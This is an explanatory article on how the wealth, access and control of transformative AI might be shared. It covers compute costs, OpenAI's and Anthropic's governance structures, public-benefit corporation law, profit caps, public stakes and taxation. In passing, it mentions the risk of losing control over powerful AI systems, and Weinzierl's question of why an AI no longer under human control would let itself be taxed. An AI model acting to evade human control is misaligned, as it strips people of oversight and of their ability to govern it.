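# Sharing the gains and the control of transformative AI: nonprofit ownership, profit caps, public stakes and compute for everyone

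## Three things that could be shared: money, access and control

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A handful of companies are trying to build it. If they succeed, their owners may grow very rich, and their managers may decide who can use a technology that most people depend on and how it behaves. Since OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, companies, researchers and politicians have proposed ways to give the public a share of the wealth or a say in the decisions. These include charities that control an AI company, limits on what investors can earn, public shareholdings, and an allotment of computing power for each person. OpenAI and Anthropic have put some of these into practice, while others are still only proposals.

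What each arrangement would share depends on how an AI company earns and spends money and on how company law separates owning a business from running it.

### How a developer makes and sells a model

A developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. Training starts with an enormous body of text. Software splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each one into a number, as the University of New Mexico's *How LLMs read* (2026) explains. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. In initial training, the model predicts the next token in a passage, and computers compare the prediction with the actual token and adjust the model's numbers slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this trillions of times. Developers then refine the model for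 particular tasks and kinds of behavior in a stage called post-training. A growing part of recent improvement comes from post-training, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

Running a trained model is called inference. The model takes in a question as tokens and produces its answer one token at a time, with a new round of calculation for each. Aubrey writes in *How the Economics of Inference Can Maximize AI Value*, an explainer from the chip company Nvidia, that initial training is essentially a one-time cost, whereas every token generated afterwards costs money. Developers therefore often charge by the token. At $10 per million tokens, a 500-token answer would cost the customer half a cent, and a long programming job that uses two million tokens would cost $20. Long jobs have become common, partly because developers now let models work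 through many intermediate steps before they answer. Bengio and colleagues credit this approach with large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

Developing a model is a one-time cost, but a developer is always working on the next one, and most of that work is experiments. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went on the final training runs of models it released. Epoch AI also estimated, from press reports, that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models for customers, against revenue of $4.5 billion. That revenue more than covered the cost of serving customers but fell far short of also covering the development of new models, so a right to a share of Anthropic's profits would have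 paid nothing that year.

The balance has since shifted. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, its largest operating expense (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

### Why compute is scarce

Compute is the computing power, mainly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run models. The chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and a single company in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Supply cannot rise quickly. Building another chip factory takes years and can cost tens of billions of dollars, and manufacturers hesitate to expand because they would bear the cost if demand fell, as Fortune (2026) reported. Parts are also scarce. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) describes shortages across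 several industries caused by AI companies' demand for high-bandwidth memory.

Estimates of the gap are rough, but all suggest demand for AI computing exceeding supply. Nvidia has indicated that worldwide production could fall about $100 billion short of its customers' needs in 2027 (Martin, 2026, *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*). Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that the number of tokens the world can serve grows three to four times a year, while demand grows about tenfold (summarised in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). These growth rates are hard to compare directly, but taken at face value, they mean that if supply and demand were equal today, demand would be around three times supply in a year. More efficient chips and software have not closed the gap, because usage has grown faster than costs have fallen (Axios, *AI's compute wars*, 2026).

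Developers respond by buying compute years ahead. According to Forlini, Anthropic has committed to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on compute and infrastructure. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, put the total as high as $750 billion including chip leases, and point out that Anthropic owes much of the money however little its customers use. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

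Giving free users or public programmes more access to AI leaves less chip time for paying customers and research teams. A developer that must raise sums of this size also needs investors, who will usually ask for a return and often for a vote.

### Shares, votes and the duties of directors

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It normally carries economic rights, which are a claim on the company's profits and value, and voting rights, which are the power to elect directors and approve major decisions. Someone with 10% of the ordinary shares receives 10% of any dividend and has 10% of the votes.

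A company can also separate money from control, so the percentage someone owns is a poor guide to how much control they have. One way to do this is to issue different classes of share. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before first selling shares to the public, describes Class A shares with one vote each and Class N shares with the same economic rights but, with narrow legal exceptions, no vote. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held 26% of OpenAI's equity in October 2025, yet it appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time.

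Directors choose the chief executive and oversee the business. They owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act with care and loyalty on behalf of others. Whom or what they serve depends on the kind of organisation.

Stockholders ultimately control an ordinary company. Only they can elect, remove or sue directors, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains, and directors are often paid partly in shares. Lawyers dispute how far a board may favour customers or the general public at the stockholders' expense. Anthropic argues that this dispute hardly matters in practice, because every mechanism that holds directors to account pushes them towards the stockholders' financial interests.

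A charity has no stockholders, and nobody may take its surplus as profit. Its directors must serve its charitable purpose, and in the United States a state attorney general, rather than an owner, polices them. A charity can own a business and spend the income on its purpose, but it cannot raise money by selling shares in itself. This is a serious handicap for an organisation that has to pay for compute. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to help it grow.

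OpenAI and Anthropic are now both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a type of for-profit company. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* chapter, which governs most PBCs, requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

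The duty is weaker than it sounds. Directors owe it to the company and its stockholders, and under the statute, members of the public are owed no duty on account of their interest in the benefit. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a company listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth if that is less. The OpenAI foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, which puts the whole company at about $500 billion. In an unlisted company of that value, stockholders would together need about $10 billion of stock to sue. A PBC must report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

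No court had ruled on the duties of directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) until July 29, 2026, when Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of the Delaware Court of Chancery decided a case summarised in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026). A private PBC short of capital had raised money from two existing investors on terms that would lift their ownership from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, saying that the board committee had not tested the market properly. When an ordinary Delaware company sells control, its directors must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. Cook held that this cannot be the sole aim in a PBC, where directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of others affected by the company, and its stated public benefit. He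 dismissed the claims. The statute protects a decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it, and the plaintiffs had challenged only the directors' handling of stockholders' financial interests.

So a PBC board can turn down money for the sake of its mission with little fear of its stockholders. But the same protection covers a board that considers the mission but gives it very little weight. Anthropic's view is that the PBC form permits directors to consider the public interest without making them answerable to the public, which is why the company added a trust.

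### Money, access and control

People who want AI to benefit everyone may want to share money, access or control. Money means income or wealth from AI companies, whether as a dividend, a grant or a public service. Access means being able to use the technology, or the compute behind it. Control means a say in how developers build AI, how it behaves and who may use it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, named all three when he wrote that he wanted "the benefits of, access to, and governance of AGI" to be fairly shared. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work.

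The sentence appears in a paper that tried to clear up the vocabulary. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, looked at what AI companies meant when they promised to "democratise" the technology, and found four meanings:

- Democratising use makes AI systems easier and cheaper for many people to use.
- Democratising development lets more people help to design, build and examine AI systems, for instance by releasing models for download or granting time on large computers.
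- Democratising profits spreads the wealth that accrues to the companies in control of advanced AI.
- Democratising governance spreads influence over decisions about AI, including decisions about use, development and profits.

Use and development are both forms of access, profits are money, and governance is control. By "democratization", companies have tended to mean access, and so have many academics. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) cites earlier work that defined the term through criteria such as affordability and accessibility.

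The four aims can conflict. Seger and colleagues observe that few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from an AI tool for discovering drugs, while anyone who had it could search for new toxins. If the public had a say, it might well vote to restrict the tool, and would then have more control but less access. People could still benefit, because licensed researchers could use the tool and the resulting medicines could go to whoever needs them. Seger and colleagues conclude from cases like this that governance comes first, because wider use, wider development and shared profits are good only to the extent that the people affected would want them, and a fair collective decision is the way to find out. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) later built on the idea of democratic governance in *Democratic AI is Possible*, with a scale of milestones for how democratic AI decisions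 are.

This is a persuasive argument about what justifies a policy, but it does not show that sharing control also leads to sharing money and access. Voters can decide against sharing profits, and a vote in one country does nothing for people elsewhere whose jobs the same model affects. Sharing money or access does not guarantee shared control either, as three examples show.

A citizen might receive a yearly dividend from a public fund that holds non-voting shares in AI companies. The dividend may rise because a developer releases a model that the citizen thinks is dangerous, but the citizen cannot object as a shareholder. The dividend also does not guarantee that the citizen can afford the best models. Investors without votes can still have leverage if they own something scarce, such as compute, but a dividend does not give the citizen that leverage. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all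 invested in Anthropic and also supply its compute, and Forlini reports Anthropic's warning that these companies could put their own computing needs first.

A person who uses a free chatbot has access to it, but no claim on the developer's profits and no vote on its rules. The service may be worth a great deal to this user and may even help them earn money, but the developer can lower the usage limits, change the model's behaviour or end the free service. Paying customers can at least threaten to leave. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many can cut back or cancel at little or no notice, as Herrera and Kahn describe. When a free user leaves, the developer loses no fee and saves the cost of the tokens.

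The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are in nearly the opposite position. According to Anthropic's registration statement, their special shares let them elect and remove a majority of the board but carry no economic rights, so they gain nothing as shareholders when the company prospers. On Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), though, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The public also has no part in choosing the trustees, since Anthropic's board picked the first ones and the trustees elect their successors. Letting the public choose the people in control would be a separate reform from taking away their profit motive.

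The main proposals differ in which of these goods they offer. Nonprofit or trust control lets people with a public purpose choose a developer's directors, but it brings in money for that purpose only if the nonprofit or trust also owns a valuable stake. Profit caps and windfall clauses (promises to give away part of any extremely large profits) share money but don't change who makes the decisions. Public ownership pays citizens through a fund or the state budget, and adds control only if the shares carry votes that somebody casts on the public's behalf. Universal basic compute would give each person access to an allotment of AI computing power, which they could use, donate or sell for money. Public computing programmes also offer access, through machines that governments pay for and open to researchers, small firms or citizens. Citizens' assemblies and similar processes provide no income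 but give the public a say in how models behave. How much control this amounts to depends on whether the developer has to follow the result.

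## Why the public might be owed a share, and the objections

A profitable company normally owes the public only taxes and obedience to the law. People who want more from AI developers have offered four reasons: the public helped to make the technology, may lose its wages to it, is exposed to its dangers, and may lose influence over governments because of it. Some of these are reasons to share money, and others are reasons to share control.

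### The public helped to make it

The US senator Bernie Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a New York Times article from June 2026, that the public should share in the wealth from AI. He says AI models learn from books, songs, journalism, computer code and conversations that people produced over generations, and could not exist without them. In his view, when a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in it. He compares AI with oil, which paid for Norway's national fund of more than $2 trillion and for the yearly dividends that Alaska sends its residents.

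Sanders also writes that the companies essentially stole the work. If they did, they owe compensation to the people whose work they copied, and a dividend for every citizen would be a poor way to pay it. The case for paying everyone depends instead on the idea that language and knowledge are a common inheritance.

But people build on that inheritance all the time without paying for it, as when engineers use calculus or novelists learn from other novels. Knowledge, unlike oil, also isn't used up when someone uses it. According to Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned. The public already gets something back, since anyone with an internet connection can use a capable chatbot free or for a modest fee.

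A defender can reply that free borrowing worked well when each borrower took a little and most gave something back. An AI developer takes in a large part of everything ever written and sells a product that competes with the writers. This is a good reason to reconsider the terms of borrowing, but it doesn't establish how large the public's share should be. Chips, electricity and engineers are necessary too, and the argument gives no reason to choose 50%, the figure Sanders proposes, over 5%. It also doesn't explain why the payments from Sanders's fund should go to Americans when people all over the world wrote the training text.

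The contribution argument supports a claim to money and, less strongly, to access, since it seems fair that people can use what they helped to make. It gives little support to a claim to control, just as writing a textbook doesn't entitle someone to a vote in the firms its readers start. Sanders wants the public to have votes and board seats, but he bases this on a different premise, that AI will transform everyone's life.

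### Insurance against losing wages

The second argument starts from the possibility that AI will do much of the work people are now paid for. Income would then move from workers to the owners of capital, or those who "own the robots", as Gardels puts it in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. By Gardels's figure, the top 10% of Americans hold 93% of all equities. Most people own little capital, so they would need a stake before their wages fell.

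Suppose an economy produces $100 of income, of which workers receive $60 and owners of capital $40. The public has a stake of a tenth of the capital, so it receives $4. AI then doubles total income to $200 but cuts the workers' share to a fifth. Wages fall from $60 to $40, while the public's capital income rises from $4 to $16. The stake makes up $12 of the $20 workers lost. If AI disappoints instead, the stake pays little, but people still have their wages.

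By late 2026 there was some evidence of job losses, though not on this scale. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 US layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026 that companies attributed to AI, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The monthly numbers vary widely. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, recorded 38,579 such cuts in May and 1,265 in October. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) says employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November and attributed 28% of them, or about 21,000, to AI. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reports that consumer product makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI. Yet US unemployment was only 4.1% in October. Young people in exposed occupations have had a harder time. Gioino reports that employment of software developers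 aged 22 to 25 has fallen about 20% from its 2024 peak.

AI has also created work. Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centres has risen 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022. Subtracting the layoff count from this figure would not show that AI has added jobs, because the construction work ends when the buildings are finished, and the layoff count omits posts that companies never advertise or leave empty when someone retires. The count also relies on employers' own explanations, and they may find it more comfortable to blame AI than to admit to weak sales. Goldman tried to avoid these problems by modelling the effect, and estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June.

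The timing of layoffs makes the figures even harder to interpret. Goldman's Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If that pattern holds, stable employment before a recession is weak evidence about how many jobs AI can replace.

The evidence on profits is thinner. By mid-2026 Anthropic's revenue was well above its computing bill, but the company also has to pay salaries and other costs, and it has made very large commitments to future computing. Lichtenberg puts worldwide AI-related capital spending for 2026 at more than $1 trillion, and nobody yet knows whether developers' owners will earn back their part of it. To confirm the insurance argument, economists would need to see both a lasting fall in labour's share of national income and a lasting rise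 in profits from AI, and they cannot establish either from layoff counts and a few quarters of revenue.

People buy insurance before they know whether they'll need it, so the lack of proof is no reason to dismiss the argument, though it does affect how much to pay. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, notes that the economist Daron Acemoglu forecasts far slower and perhaps permanently limited displacement. If that forecast is right, only cheap insurance would be worth buying.

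### Taxing the gains instead of owning them

A government can support people who lose their wages without owning companies, by taxing those who gain and giving the money to those who lose. But governments now depend heavily on taxing work. About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). If wages shrink, this revenue will fall just as more people need help.

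The two economists work out the consequences in a companion technical paper, *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026). (Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) In their model, the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of the economy's output, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is the share of income going to capital and ε measures how strongly people cut their working hours when take-home pay falls. Take ε to be 0.5. When labour receives 60% of income, the ceiling is about 46% of output. When labour receives 10%, the ceiling is under 10%, however high the tax rate.

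Korinek and Lockwood therefore recommend that governments move towards taxing consumption while people still do most of the economy's spending. Owners of capital pay such a tax whenever they spend, and a constant rate does not discourage saving the way a tax on investment returns does. A 25% tax on purchases reduces what people can buy by as much as a 20% tax on both wages and existing wealth, since under either one $100 buys $80 worth of goods. A consumption tax would need a rate of about 37.5% to replace all current US taxes.

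They therefore advise that a government can tax consumers' chatbot subscriptions but should exempt AI that businesses use in production. They also say it should not yet tax compute, because that would discourage investment. *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, opposes any tax on AI use and disputes the assumption that AI will quickly destroy the labour tax base. It accepts, however, that governments may need to rethink how they tax profits, capital gains and consumption.

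Korinek and Lockwood also consider a more distant stage in which AI systems produce most of the output and reinvest it in more data centres and power plants. Little of this output would reach human consumers, so a consumption tax would miss it, and governments would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, where taking more now leaves less to grow. In the simplest version of the model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at around 4%.

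Weinzierl doubts that this last stage is coherent. If people still control the AI, taxing capital is nothing new, since most countries already tax dividends and corporate profits. If they do not, he asks why the AI would allow anyone to tax it.

Korinek and Lockwood see public shareholdings as a complement to taxes. The income from shares rises with AI profits without a new tax law, and it need not discourage investment if the government buys the shares with ordinary tax revenue. A government that takes shares without paying, as Sanders proposes, may make investors fear that it will do so again. Taxes, however, can fall on any business that profits from AI, and a country with no AI developers of its own can still tax the AI services its residents buy.

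Whichever method a government chooses, the insurance argument supports sharing money, because someone who has lost a salary needs an income, and a vote on how a model behaves doesn't provide one.

### Would competition leave a profit to share?

Special taxes on AI profits and public stakes in developers will raise large sums only if the developers earn large profits, and competition could prevent that. If several companies sell models of similar quality, each can cut its price to attract customers, until prices barely cover costs and a normal return to investors. Customers then receive most of the gains, and shares in a developer earn the public no more than shares in any other business.

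Korinek and Lockwood think the AI industry may become concentrated enough to generate substantial monopoly profits. The shortage of compute also lets AI companies charge more for now, although chip suppliers may collect much of the extra revenue. Both are reasons to expect some exceptional profit, though it is not guaranteed.

A large profit can also be less exceptional than it looks. Suppose ten companies each invest $10 billion, nine fail, and the tenth earns $100 billion. The winner's investors have made ten times their money, but investors in the ten companies as a group have only broken even. If they had expected the government to take half of the winner's earnings, they would have expected to lose money and might never have invested. Economists call a return above what was needed to induce the investment "rent". A government can tax rent heavily without deterring investment, but Korinek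 and Lockwood concede that rent is hard to distinguish from a reward for risk.

Workers could lose their wages even if competition kept developers' profits low, and much of the money might then go to owners of things in fixed supply, such as land or rare earth deposits. Insurance for workers should therefore draw on more than the profits of a few developers. As Gardels describes it, the public wealth fund that OpenAI proposed in April 2026 would invest in both AI companies and the wider set of firms that adopt AI.

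### The public bears the danger

OpenAI's proposal also warned of serious risks, including the misuse of AI in cybersecurity and biology, and the loss of control over increasingly powerful systems. These could harm people who never used the product and had no chance to refuse the risk. Such people would bear much of the loss from a disaster, though the profits from success go to the owners. On this argument, the public deserves either payment for bearing the risk or a say in how much of it developers may take.

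Liability and regulation seem to address the risk of harm from AI more directly. Liability law makes a company compensate the people it harms, which gives it a reason to be careful. A regulator can forbid a dangerous release before anyone gets hurt. A public dividend does neither, and people who live partly on AI profits have a reason to tolerate more risk. The Cato Institute raises a similar worry about governments, which Gioino describes as referees with a financial stake in the game.

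Liability has a limit, however, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. If a developer worth $500 billion takes a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $20 billion, but the developer can expect to pay at most $5 billion, so its owners bear at most a quarter of the expected harm. Victims would also have to trace the harm to a particular model, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no working court to hear the case.

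This is a strong argument against relying on lawsuits alone, but it favours regulation, or a public vote on risky decisions, over shares. If a disaster bankrupted the developer, the public's shares would probably be worthless when victims needed the money. So the risk argument mainly supports giving the public control. It supports giving the public money only if the government collects it in advance and keeps it somewhere safer than AI stocks. It also counts against unrestricted access to the most dangerous capabilities.

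### Governments that no longer need their citizens

Citizens of a democracy can vote out a government that ignores them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments also treat people tolerably because they need them to work, pay taxes and staff offices and armies. Even a dictator depends on police officers who might refuse an order. If AI took over these roles, governments would lose much of their practical reason to keep citizens healthy, educated and content. Automated surveillance and weapons would also make protest less effective. Elections might continue, but a government would have less to lose by weakening them.

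Kulveit and colleagues expect similar changes in the economy and culture to reinforce this one. For example, companies that replace workers grow richer and can spend the money lobbying against rules that would slow further replacement. Nobody has to plan this outcome, unlike a deliberate seizure of power with AI.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a related argument based on countries rich in oil and minerals. A government funded by oil gains little revenue by educating its people, and such countries tend to have slower growth and more poverty, which economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine think AI will give governments and companies a similar incentive to invest in machines instead of people. They expect the effect to be stronger because AI keeps improving and could replace officials and soldiers as well as taxpayers. One warning sign would be a change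 in where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

But countries with similar resources have treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine themselves cite a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea were still at 109. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its people have prospered. Another study that Drago and Laine cite found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did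 not.

Drago and Laine answer that Oman's rulers spent generously because they feared revolt, and that AI would give rulers less to fear. Norway is also only a partial test, because oil money replaced some of its taxes but the country still depended on Norwegians to work, run the ministries and serve in the army. No state has yet been able to do without its people altogether. The evidence from oil is good reason to worry about countries with weak institutions, but a much poorer guide to how an established democracy would fare.

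*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) separately objects that these scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalls while people are still needed for much of the work, they keep their leverage.

If the power argument is right, paying everyone an income from AI taxes could make matters worse. Citizens would depend on the government for income, while the government would no longer depend on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would give the state economic leverage over its people, since it could cut the payments or attach conditions. Personally owned shares would be harder to take away than a yearly grant, but owners would still rely on the state's courts to protect their property. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI tokens, urges passing such taxes early, while governments still have a reason to serve citizens, but an early law would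 help only as long as later governments kept it.

The argument therefore most strongly supports sharing control. Kulveit and colleagues call for stronger democratic processes and human oversight of critical decisions, though they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Drago and Laine also want wide access to AI tools that make people more productive, so that companies and governments continue to need people. They still expect fewer and fewer people to be able to compete with AI, but hope that by then ownership and control of AI will have spread widely enough to protect those who can't.

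## Limits on profit: OpenAI's cap and the windfall clause

An AI developer that wants to share extreme riches with the public can promise only the part of its profits above some very high level. The promise costs investors nothing if the company fails or does moderately well, so the company can still raise money. OpenAI made such a promise in 2019 and dropped it in 2025. Researchers at Oxford designed another, the windfall clause, for any developer to sign.

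### How OpenAI capped its investors' returns

OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general in the company's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that its board had concluded by 2018 that donations would never pay for the compute it needed. In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" business that the nonprofit would control and in which investors and employees could hold a financial interest (OpenAI, 2019).

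Each investor signed a contract that capped OpenAI's total payout on the investment at a multiple of the amount invested. Court documents call this cap the target redemption amount. Once an investor had received it, any further profit on that investment belonged to the nonprofit. The multiple was 100 for the first round, which included Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation. As TechCrunch pointed out at the time, someone who invested $10 million would have to receive $1 billion before the cap had any effect. The University of Michigan invested $20 million and has a target redemption amount of $2 billion, according to Ground News' *Michigan's $20 Million OpenAI Bet Becomes A $2 Billion Jackpot*.

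OpenAI did not have to make payouts on a schedule. It warned investors that it might never make a profit and could put all its cash back into research. Only board members with no financial stake could vote on payouts.

OpenAI expected to offer lower multiples as the risk fell, but it negotiated each cap separately and did not publish a list. Microsoft, which was not part of the first round, invested $1 billion in July 2019. Its terms came out years later, when Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued both companies for abandoning the nonprofit's mission. Heath (2026), in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes them from a filing by Musk's lawyers:

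| Microsoft's investment | Multiple | Most it could receive |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (2019) | 20 | $20 billion |
| $2 billion (2021) | 6 | $12 billion |
| $10 billion (2023) | 6 | $60 billion |
| $13 billion in total | about 7 | $92 billion |

The total matches the $92 billion target in Microsoft's planning documents, which Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported from the trial. The multiples also fit Altman's 2021 remark, recalled in the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, that the cap was in "single digits now".

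The caps came down, but they were still generous. Microsoft's finance chief wrote in an internal email about the 2019 deal that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, and that it was neither "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". Musk similarly testified that a company with a "super high" cap is "really a for-profit", according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026). That is true until investors reach the cap. The public had a claim only on profits above the cap, which OpenAI's leaders said they expected to be by far the larger part.

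Accounts of the order of payment differ in detail. Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model* puts early investors and employees first, Microsoft second and the nonprofit last. According to the filing that Heath quotes, the 2023 agreement gave Microsoft 49% of profits and the nonprofit 2% until outside investors had received everything due to them. In both accounts, the nonprofit would get very little until OpenAI had paid the investors in full, and would then get all further profits.

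The nonprofit's 2% came from its own small capped stake. In 2019 it handed over intellectual property valued at $60.8 million, for which it could receive up to 100 times as much, or $6.08 billion. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said OpenAI had to make $275 billion to pay every holder's target under the 2023 terms (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Subtracting the nonprofit's $6.08 billion leaves about $269 billion for everyone else. Musk's lawyers put the figure for outside investors at $261 billion, perhaps because they left out employees.

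The 2023 agreement also let the caps grow, by 20% a year from 2025 according to reports that year in The Information and The Economist. OpenAI did not publicly acknowledge the change, but evidence at the trial confirmed it for Microsoft, whose $92 billion cap was also to rise with inflation.

### The cap compared with a 26% stake

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares, whose returns rise with the value of the company without limit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% and Microsoft about 27%. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47% or so, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

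To compare the two arrangements, let V be everything the company ever pays out to its owners, and K the most that the investors and employees can receive under their caps. Leaving aside the nonprofit's small capped stake, the nonprofit gets nothing while V is below K, and V − K after that. With ordinary shares it gets 0.26V from the first dollar. The two amounts are equal when

V − K = 0.26V, or V = K/0.74, which is about 1.35K.

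The nonprofit does better with the shares below that point and with the cap above it. With K at $269 billion, that point is about $364 billion. If nobody is paid in the meantime and all of K grows by 20% a year, K reaches $558 billion after four years and $1,666 billion after ten. The table shows what the nonprofit would receive in each case, in billions of dollars.

| Total paid out (V) | Original cap (K = 269) | Cap after 4 years (K = 558) | Cap after 10 years (K = 1,666) | 26% of shares |
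|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52 |
| 364 | 95 | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| 500 | 231 | 0 | 0 | 130 |
| 1,000 | 731 | 442 | 0 | 260 |
| 3,000 | 2,731 | 2,442 | 1,334 | 780 |

The $500 billion row is not enough to judge whether the exchange was fair, even though OpenAI was worth about that much at the time, because a company's market value is an average over many possible futures. Suppose OpenAI had an even chance of paying out $1 trillion or nothing. The average payout would still be $500 billion, and 26% of the shares would still be worth $130 billion. But under the original cap, the nonprofit would receive $731 billion half the time, or about $366 billion on average. The cap is worth more to the nonprofit when the future is more uncertain, because investors bear most of the loss in bad outcomes and the nonprofit takes nearly all the gain in the best ones.

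The 20% growth has the opposite effect. Few companies grow by 20% a year for long. If OpenAI's value rose by 10% a year from $500 billion while K rose by 20% from $269 billion, K would exceed OpenAI's value in the eighth year, and the nonprofit's remainder would be zero. A company that kept reinvesting its cash, as OpenAI planned to, could have delayed payouts until the caps no longer limited anything.

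The foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Starting from $500 billion, and ignoring new share issues, a tenfold rise would make the company worth about $5 trillion. If OpenAI reached that value in five years and paid it all out, the nonprofit would get about $4.3 trillion under the old arrangement, compared with $1.3 trillion from the 26% stake plus whatever the warrant adds. If it took the full 15 years, K would have grown to about $4.1 trillion and the old arrangement would give the nonprofit under $0.9 trillion, so the 26% stake would be worth more even without the warrant. Whether the public lost by the exchange therefore depends on both how rich OpenAI becomes and how soon it would have paid its investors.

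These sums are based on the 2023 terms. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of lawyers and campaigners that includes a former OpenAI employee, notes that the company has not disclosed the final caps or the number of shares in the warrant. Investors who joined after 2023 would have increased K. The 26% can also shrink as OpenAI issues new shares.

### Why OpenAI dropped the cap

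Altman explained the decision in a letter to employees, which OpenAI (2025) published that May. He wrote that a cap made sense when it looked as though one AGI project might dominate, but not with many strong companies in the field. He added that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars, and might eventually need trillions, to make its services widely available.

Altman's argument works better as an argument about raising money. If competition will keep any one company from earning extreme profits, a cap on those profits should matter little to investors, and the nonprofit could have kept it. But investors choosing between OpenAI and a rival without a cap will prefer the rival, even if they think the cap is unlikely to matter. OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that many potential investors had turned the company down because of its structure, and that those who did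 invest had made their money conditional on changing it. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman also wanted an arrangement that outsiders could understand and that would make it easier to buy other companies.

The critics accept that new investors might have insisted on uncapped shares, but they deny that OpenAI had to lift the caps on money it had already received. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz argues that lifting those caps handed Microsoft and other investors hundreds of billions of dollars for nothing. Some investors had the right to demand their money back if the change did not go through. Mowshowitz doubts they would have done so, since they had invested when the company was worth less than $200 billion and it was now worth $500 billion.

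Microsoft, however, could have blocked the restructuring. According to the newsletter Obsolete, Microsoft agreed to it in return for a $135 billion stake and changes to its partnership with OpenAI. OpenAI may have had to give its largest investor something, and new shareholders would not have wanted to be paid only after $269 billion of older claims. This explains why the nonprofit had to bargain, but not whether it got a good price.

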